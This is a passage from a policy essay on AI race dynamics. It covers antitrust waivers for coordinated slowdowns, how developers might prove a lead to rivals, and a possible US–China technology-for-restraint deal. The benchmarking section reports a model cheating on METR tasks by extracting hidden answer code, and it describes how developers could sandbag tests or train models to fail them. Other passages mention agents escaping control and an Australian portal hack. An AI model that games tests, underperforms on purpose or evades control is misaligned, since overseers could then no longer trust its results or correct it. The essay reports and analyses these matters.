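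Few officials have supported an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also lobbying for regulation, The Indian Express reported. His predecessor Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, both consider existing law sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division, offered to meet any leading AI firm with a specific concern. The European Union's chief competition enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

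The firms also disagreed about what they needed. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. By October, though, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

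Much of this disagreement is about which activities the firms want to coordinate. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same approach could cover reports of dangerous model behaviour, but not necessarily agreements about release dates or development speed.

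Firms also lack general guidance, since the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies began consulting on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. In September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety.

Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that November opposed an exemption and favoured guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and published a selection of anonymous answers, so this is only a rough measure of opinion among antitrust lawyers. Customers could still sue under guidance, because it limits only what the agencies will prosecute.

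### Safety or higher profits?

It is hard to tell a useful slowdown from a cartel. Suppose a year's delay costs AI customers $40 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The reduction in risk is worth $100 billion on average, so the public gains $60 billion. A court that ignored safety, as in the engineers' case, would count only the $40 billion loss. If the delay instead lowered the risk by a tenth of a point, the reduction would be worth $10 billion and the public would lose $30 billion. The firms might still agree to the delay if it saved them money on research or kept prices high, so their willingness to agree is weak evidence that the delay is worthwhile.

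The firms could also agree to too little restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing models, firms ignore the harm a disaster does to everyone else, so they may keep racing when the public would want them to stop. Without an exemption, fear of lawsuits would make that problem worse.

Critics suspect that the leaders want protection from smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI firm Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

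However, a slowdown that bound only the leaders would do little to protect their profits, since everyone else could use the time to catch up. It would be much more profitable if regulation also held back the laggards, and Ferguson called this combination of regulation and an exemption "moat-digging". An exemption would be easier to justify if the leaders had to slow down while smaller firms remained free to approach the same level of capability.

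Agreements about safety can also make products less safe. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on technology to clean exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI firms that agreed on a common set of tests might similarly stop looking for dangers that the tests didn't cover. An agreement that set a minimum and left each firm free to do more would avoid this.

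The waiver Amodei requested would cover conversations, but it would not obviously allow one firm to pay another. A leader that paid a close rival to pause would be making a deal much like pay-for-delay, and would have no patent to justify it. Offering the rival technical help with safety would be legally safer, because customers would benefit too, but the rival might not think that help was worth giving up a good chance of winning.

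## Can an AI developer prove its lead without giving it away?

A firm can usually publish evidence of its lead without anyone's permission. But an AI developer's best evidence concerns systems it hasn't released, and much of that evidence would help a rival build the same systems.

To discourage a laggard, the developer has to show how capable its unreleased systems are, what resources it can use to improve them, and how likely its lead is to last. In the opening example, all three affect whether the laggard's chance of winning is nearer 0.4 or 0.1.

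A public benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, gives only partial evidence of capability. It covers only the models that developers submit and the tasks that somebody can score. It reveals little about how much computing power a developer has left. A series of scores gives some idea of the pace of progress, but only if the developer releases its models soon after building them. Once a model scores nearly 100%, the benchmark can't show how much further ahead its developer is.

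### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

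| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A weaker rival whose own model reached ten hours might think it had almost caught up or that it was hopelessly behind. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

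The testing software can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. With the second software, it scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

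ARC Prize treats these as measures of different things. Scores from the standard software allow models from different developers to be compared under the same conditions, while the other scores show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Both are legitimate, but comparing one kind with the other exaggerates progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard software. That comparison makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's, but it is 8 times as high under the same conditions.

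### How a developer can look weaker than it is

A developer can also hide its strength by choosing which software to test its model with. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning and compress its conversations. OpenAI wanted the higher score, but a developer that wanted to look weak could leave such settings off. It could also tell the model to think less. With the standard software, Astra scored only 17.5% at low effort. The developer could also train a model to fail particular tests, or withhold its best one.

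Test results are better evidence of strength than of weakness. If the questions are secret and the model can't cheat, a high score shows that the model can do at least that much, while a low score may only show that nobody tried hard to bring out its abilities. So a leader can prove that it is ahead more easily than a laggard can prove that it has fallen behind or stopped.

A developer can also understate its progress in a written report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

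METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration in its AI development, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer that would have to admit crossing such a threshold has a reason to prefer a lower estimate of the acceleration, even if it wants its rivals to believe a higher one.

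### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators with access to a developer's internal records can avoid some of these problems. In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they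 cover.

Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company shows evaluators evidence that it withholds from the public, which gets the evaluators' conclusions instead. Some of this evidence could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

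An investigation that METR began before Amodei's pledge shows what a rival could learn this way. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The estimate included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

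Evidence like this could persuade a laggard that a lead will last. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. But the estimate of acceleration is sensitive to the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

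The public also can't check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what was driving the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

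A rival therefore has to take the evaluator's conclusion largely on trust, but it may not need much trust. As in the earlier example of an outside examiner, it may stop racing even if it thinks the evaluator would mistake a small gap for a large one almost half the time. If it fears the leader's victory enough to need 8/9 certainty that the gap is large, it has to believe that the chance of this mistake is below one in eight. An evaluator good enough to persuade a commercial rival may therefore fail to persuade a frightened government.

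### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

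Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors have no access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another, and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

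Publication rules also limit what an outsider can learn. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

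While OpenAI was finalising the contracts, it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

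All these assessments concern safety. A team looking for misbehaviour in one training run has no reason to work out how many months OpenAI is ahead, and OpenAI has not asked anyone to certify its lead to a competitor.

### What each kind of proof gives away

| Method | What it can establish | What it gives away | Whom the rival must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | One ability at one moment | That the feat is possible, and outputs to train on if rivals can use the model | Almost nobody, if the rival sets the task |
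| Outside evaluator | Capability, resources and pace, if the developer opens its records | The conclusions, and anything the evaluator leaks | The evaluator, and the developer's reasons for redacting |
| Government institute | The same, including tests that use state secrets | Commercial secrets to a government | That government |
| Evidence of computing power | Resources | The size and location of data centres | Few people, if it can count them itself |
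| Secure hardware | Capability on an agreed test | The result | Whoever makes and guards the machine |

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test some models before release. An institute that doesn't depend on the developer for access or money may convince domestic competitors more easily than an evaluator the developer chose. But a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to believe an American agency that said an American developer was ahead, because the American government would gain from being believed.

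A rival can check some evidence of computing power for itself, because large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. But this evidence reveals little about how well a developer uses its chips. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival that tracked only that growth would have missed the acceleration. The developer may also want to hide its data centres from a rival that might sabotage them.

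### Showing a secret to a sealed machine

Secure hardware could let a rival test a secret system without learning how it works. The idea comes from an older problem about selling inventions. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million with an investor's help and $40 million without it. The investor won't pay before seeing the invention, but doesn't need to pay afterwards. So the inventor keeps it secret and settles for $40 million.

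In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that each side instead send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. This sealed part of a computer runs programs without letting even the machine's owner read the data.

1. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent.
2. The agents negotiate a price, up to a limit that the investor has set.
3. If both accept, the machine releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

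In the model, the two sides split the extra $60 million equally, so the investor pays $70 million. Both do better than they would without the machine. The price limit also protects the investor if its agent mistakenly offers too much.

The machine is safe only if its operator wouldn't expect to gain from stealing the secret. Suppose a single operator who steals it has a 90% chance of being caught and paying a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $90 million, and the operator has a 10% chance of keeping the secret, so secrets worth up to $900 million are safe. For more valuable inventions, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among machines from several providers, so that stealing it would require several providers to collude. If a secret is still too valuable to protect fully, the inventor can disclose part of it.

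A leader that only wants to prove its lead never has to hand over the secret, so it could use a simpler version. The laggard would supply a test, the leader would load its model, and the machine would release only the score. The leader couldn't train its model for a test it hadn't seen. If the machine had no outside connection, the leader also couldn't have people secretly answer the test. If the laggard loaded its own model too, the machine could reveal only whether the leader's score beat the laggard's by an agreed margin.

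Zero-knowledge proofs can do something similar without special hardware. These mathematical methods let one side prove a claim without revealing anything except that it is true. But Stephenson and colleagues warn that a buyer may not know which claims to ask about. A buyer who asks only for proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel might expect a forklift and get an elephant. Similarly, a laggard that sees proof of one excellent score doesn't know whether the system can do anything else.

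### When the rivals are hostile states

Stephenson and colleagues designed their solution for inventors and investors, and several parts of it fail between hostile states, most obviously the penalty. If a lead in AI is worth $10 trillion and the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty has to exceed $1.1 trillion. No court could make a major power pay that, and a government that had ordered the theft would protect the people who carried it out.

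Using several providers helps only if they are independent. Ten companies in one country may all have to obey the same government. The machines would therefore have to come from several countries, including some that neither rival controls.

The hardware is also hard to trust. Existing secure chips have flaws that let attackers recover secrets, for example by measuring how a chip behaves while it runs. The laggard may suspect that a chip designed in the leader's country contains a hidden way to fake the result, while the leader may suspect that the laggard will take the chip apart if it keeps the machine. The two sides could choose chips at random from a large batch, let each side's engineers examine some of them, run the test under joint guard in a third country, and destroy the machine afterwards. Even then, a leader might refuse to run its most valuable model in a room with its rival's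 engineers.

Two states could start by testing a less valuable model, such as an older one from the leader that is still better than the laggard's best. A high score would prove that the leader was at least that far ahead, and the leader would lose less if the model were stolen. But a sealed machine can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the laggard would still have to judge from other evidence whether the lead would last.

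### When proof helps the rival

Even a result disclosed without technical details can help a rival by showing that something is possible. The model by Bimpikis and colleagues includes this effect. Stephenson and colleagues argue that news of the Manhattan Project's controlled chain reaction would have been enough to steer competing programmes away from dead ends. That is plausible, but nobody can test it, because the United States kept the news secret.

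In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI published charts showing that the model's answers improved when it reasoned for longer, but hid the raw reasoning, partly to protect its lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed a similar model that November and released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek may have learned from the charts that the approach was worth pursuing, but it caught up so quickly that it had probably already started work on it.

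A rival can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which researchers call distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this, but didn't publish it. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, though it acknowledged that its training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's figures, and they don't show how much the exchanges helped the three companies.

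The danger that a rival will train on a model's answers comes mostly from selling access to the model. An evaluator can learn a lot about the model's capabilities from a few thousand questions and keep the answers private, which leaves the rival with almost nothing to train on.

### Reactions to DeepSeek and Mythos

R1 showed that a laggard was closer than many Americans had thought. President Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call", and Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 came out that the model was about two weeks away. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, the day after R1's release, too soon for R1 to have caused it.

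Investors initially seemed to expect less spending on chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Alphabet and Amazon nevertheless announced large spending increases in February. So R1 didn't make them slow down, but both had already raised their spending sharply in 2024, before R1 came out.

There is better evidence that R1 changed what Chinese companies did. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for keeping models closed, but in February 2025 Baidu announced that it would make its next major model freely available, and Li cited DeepSeek's example. This changed how Baidu competed, but it doesn't show that Baidu put more resources into the race.

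Claude Mythos Preview is closer to a leader revealing its strength. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. This also kept the model's outputs from most rivals, although they still learned from the announcement what such a model could do. American financial officials discussed the danger of attacks with the heads of large banks, which is evidence that people prepared for attacks, not that AI development sped up.

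Chinese laboratories were already trying to catch up, so warnings from officials or boasts from companies can't show that Mythos made the laboratories try harder. Better evidence would be a budget, chip order or release date that changed after April in a way no earlier plan explains.

Rivals could also have drawn the wrong conclusion from Mythos. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Mythos could look like a single jump in otherwise steady progress if you consider only public models. Anthropic's faster pace becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. A laggard that saw only the public models could have expected Anthropic to return to its old pace, and so stayed in the race.

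## Could the United States and China trade technology for restraint in AI?

By most measures the United States is ahead of China in AI, so it would be the leader in a trade of technology for restraint, and China would be the laggard. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up repeatedly. None of the agreements they announced was a trade of this kind.

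### What the two governments have agreed

The main written commitments came from a meeting between the United States and China in Washington in September. The two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which contain nearly the same commitments, although the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

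Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads it for China. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent made no commitment to slow AI development. The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported.

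Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

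None of these agreements limits AI development or spending. Exchanging testing methods leaves each country free to release whatever it likes, and an incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong. The military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

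### How far behind is China?

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This gap can differ from the gap between China and the United States, because American firms also release open models and some Chinese models are closed. If an American firm released the best open model, for example, the gap between open and closed models would shrink without any change in China's position. People often treat the two gaps as the same because many of the best open models are Chinese.

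A direct comparison gives a larger gap. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate measures the time between an American model reaching a score on an index of many benchmarks and a Chinese model matching it. The four months between OpenAI's preview of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1 are at the short end of that range.

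User ratings suggest an even closer race. In Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the best Chinese chatbot trailed the best American one by 1.7% in February 2025, down from 9.3% in January 2024. But nobody can convert these percentages into a lead in months, and users comparing answers to everyday questions may not notice differences that matter in research or cyberattacks.

All these measures cover only models that outsiders can use. American laboratories have withheld some of their strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while a developer that plans to give its model away has less reason to delay release. The gap between the best internal models is therefore probably somewhat larger than the public gap, perhaps four months to a year, though a Chinese laboratory could also have a system it hasn't revealed.

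If American AI development has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for one kind of progress at Anthropic, a seven-month lag also amounts to twice as much progress as before.

### Chips as a bargaining asset

China is much further behind in computing power. Among the large AI computing clusters that Epoch AI could identify in 2025, about 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's total, and Chinese owners may have been better at hiding their clusters. A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments, so this gap is a better indicator of the next few years than a comparison of today's models.

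The United States maintains the gap by restricting exports. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms can buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow these sales, he asked for a quarter of the revenue in return, but not for any restraint in AI.

Export controls could help the leader bargain. In the opening example, the prize is worth 100 and racing costs the laggard 20. Suppose the controls cost the leader 5 in lost sales and lower the laggard's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.3. The laggard now expects to gain 10 from racing instead of 20, so the leader can pay it half as much to drop out. If the controls lowered the chance to 0.2, the laggard would expect to gain nothing from racing and the leader wouldn't need a deal.

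The leader loses this advantage if it compensates the laggard with chips. Once the laggard has them, its chance of winning returns to 0.4, and it again needs 20 to stay out of the race. Relaxing the controls is therefore a good offer only if the laggard can't use the chips to race, or if the leader keeps providing something else that the laggard would lose by racing.

China also has to want the chips. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". A government that fears being cut off may prefer a worse chip it can make at home. If China expects its own chips to improve, it has a reason to wait, because American controls will matter less each year and the United States will have to offer more. For the same reason, the United States would do better to bargain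 soon.

The United States may also need chips for other bargains, and a chip licence that it trades for minerals can't also be traded for restraint in AI. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths and other critical minerals, and it has used export restrictions in the wider trade dispute. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), China has suspended some of those restrictions until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi will next meet on 14 and 15 December.

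### What could change hands

Clare and colleagues distinguish three ways of sharing the benefits of AI between countries: sharing resources such as computing power, widening access to AI systems, and sharing the profits. The United States could also offer safety methods or a joint project. Each would leave the United States in a different position if the deal broke down.

| What the United States could give | Could it take it back? | Would it help China in a later race? | Restraint it could ask for |
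|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to China | No, but it could stop further sales | Yes, directly | A limit on the number of chips that China uses for its largest models |
| Chips rented to Chinese firms in other countries | Yes, immediately | Yes, because China keeps the models it trains on them | A limit on the size of each training run |
| Access to American models | Yes | Yes, through faster research and distillation | No training on the models' outputs |
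| Safety methods | No | A little, if they also make models more useful | Use of the methods before release |
| A share of AI profits | Future payments only | Yes, if China spends the money on research | No training runs above an agreed size |
| A share in a joint project | Partly, by excluding Chinese staff | Yes, because they keep what they have learned | The closure of competing national projects |

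Renting chips to China can provide the same computing power as selling them while giving the United States more leverage. Suppose the United States supplies 10,000 chips a month and China breaks the agreement after a year. China would have 120,000 chips to race with if it had bought them and none if it had rented them in a third country, although it would keep any model it had finished training. The owner of the data centre can also see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, which would make a limit on training runs easier to check.

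American policy has moved against renting out computing power. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. This closes a route Chinese firms could use to avoid the export controls, but unless the department makes exceptions, it also removes the most easily revoked form of computing power from any deal.

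Access to American models would be a concession, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their services in China. It would also be hard to provide access without making copying possible. Quartz (2026) reported that in July Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign models if the government found that their developers were "stealing from our great companies". A provider can limit each customer's usage and look for suspicious patterns, but even a customer doing ordinary work collects outputs that it could train a model on.

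Giving China a share of the profits would be technically simpler but politically harder. The profits belong to private firms, so the American government would first have to tax them or persuade the firms to give them up, and then defend paying the money to China. A joint project, which Goldstein and Salib propose, would do more to ease each country's fear of losing, since both would own the result. But it would expose each country's best methods to the other from the start.

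### Would the bargain hold?

The technology-sharing deal that Stafford and Trager describe requires a medium-sized gap between the rivals, high stakes, and ordinary discoveries of moderate value. In practice, the leader must also be able to share useful technology without sharing dangerous technology, and each side must be able to detect cheating.

Whether the gap is the right size for a deal depends on what counts as a discovery. In Stafford and Trager's main example, a discovery takes an average of 2.5 periods of research, and the deal works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If a period is one month, a seven-month gap is almost three discoveries, and the leader would refuse to share. If a period is three months, the same gap is less than one discovery, and the laggard would rather race. So the estimates of China's lag are compatible with a deal, but they aren't enough to establish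 that one is possible.

The two sides must also agree, at least roughly, on who is ahead. American officials are confident that the United States is. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported in May that Bessent didn't think the talks would be happening if China were leading. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation in July, saying Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead. Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 50% chance of winning and Washington puts that chance at 10%. With the numbers in the opening example, Beijing would want at least 30 to stop, and Washington would offer no more than 10. Governments may not believe what they say in public, but neither could easily win support at home for a deal that contradicted its public position.

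The stakes are high, which gives the leader in the model a reason to share, but that leader can only share or race. The American government can also slow China down with export controls, and it has so far preferred this to trading technology for restraint. High stakes make export controls more attractive too. If the controls work well enough, the United States gets most of what a deal would give it without having to trust China. A deal becomes more attractive if China overcomes the controls, but China will then be closer behind and will ask for more.

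The third condition looks doubtful. In the model, no gap between the rivals allows a deal when ordinary discoveries are very valuable. AI products are already valuable, and both governments expect them to become far more so. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good". Safety methods avoid this problem because they have less commercial value, but that also makes a rival unlikely to offer much restraint in exchange for them.

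Some useful technology is easier to separate from dangerous technology than others. Americans could explain how to test AI agents for misbehavior without explaining how to build a better agent. But they couldn't share only the useful abilities of a general-purpose model, because a model that can find software flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker to exploit. Chips present the same problem, since the same ones can be used to train a medical system or a cyberweapon.

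Cheating would be easiest to detect if the deal limited very large training runs, which are hard to hide. Counting China's chips is harder. Export records omit any smuggled chips, and American investigators have been looking into alleged smuggling of top-end chips to China. The records also omit chips made in China, and as that production grows, the United States will lose both leverage and information. A chip count also wouldn't detect a better training method, which might let a country defeat the limit's purpose without exceeding it.

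The promise also has to hold after the leaders who made it leave office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* points out that Trump has two years left in office. A Chinese government that gave up part of its research in 2027 would have to rely on an unknown American president to keep delivering the technology in 2030.

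Together, these conditions make a large trade unlikely for now. The most serious obstacles are the disagreement about who is ahead and the American preference for controls, because better inspection technology wouldn't remove either. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, similarly called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

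### Objections in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration opposes restraint partly because it wants American laboratories to keep their lead. Bessent argued in November that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, giving China technology would weaken the protection that the deal was meant to provide. Trump also objects to the limits themselves. He told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, though he added that "we have to be careful".

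Bessent did see a role for common rules based on American standards. He said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and then "roll those out to the world". In an exchange on those terms, China would have to adopt its rival's standards as well as accept second place.

Chinese officials object most directly to the export controls. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule on remote access. It quotes He Weiwen, a researcher, as saying that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. If China regards the controls as illegitimate, it will see their removal as correcting a wrong and won't think it owes anything in return.

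Many Chinese commentators also think the controls will fail, and argued in July that further restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Anyone who believes this has little reason to accept limits on Chinese research in return for chips. Even so, Xi called in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI safety risks, and after the May summit Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising. But China would give up much less by cooperating against shared dangers than by agreeing to stay behind.

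### Starting with a limited exchange

The United States and China can make a small exchange of technology for controlling AI agents without first settling which country is ahead or stopping their research. Both countries gain if the other's agents are less likely to escape control. American officials did something similar when they publicly described a nuclear lock so that Soviet engineers could copy it.

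The incident channel is an obvious place to begin because the two governments have already agreed to it. They first need to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, suggested three possible cases to the news agency AFP: a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, and a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has described another, in which AI agents enter sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and the government responsible has to assure the other that it isn't attacking. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already hacked into an Australian government data portal.

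A message through the channel wouldn't be enough in that case, because an attacker would also claim the attack was an accident. The claim would be more convincing if the sender immediately supplied the agents' activity records and helped shut the agents down. The two governments could agree in advance which records to hand over and practise doing so.

The two countries could then move on to testing. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could enforce such requirements under its own law, without inspectors from the other side. American testers can already download and examine China's open models, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American ones. The United States could therefore offer more information about its own tests in return for a Chinese commitment to test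 before release.

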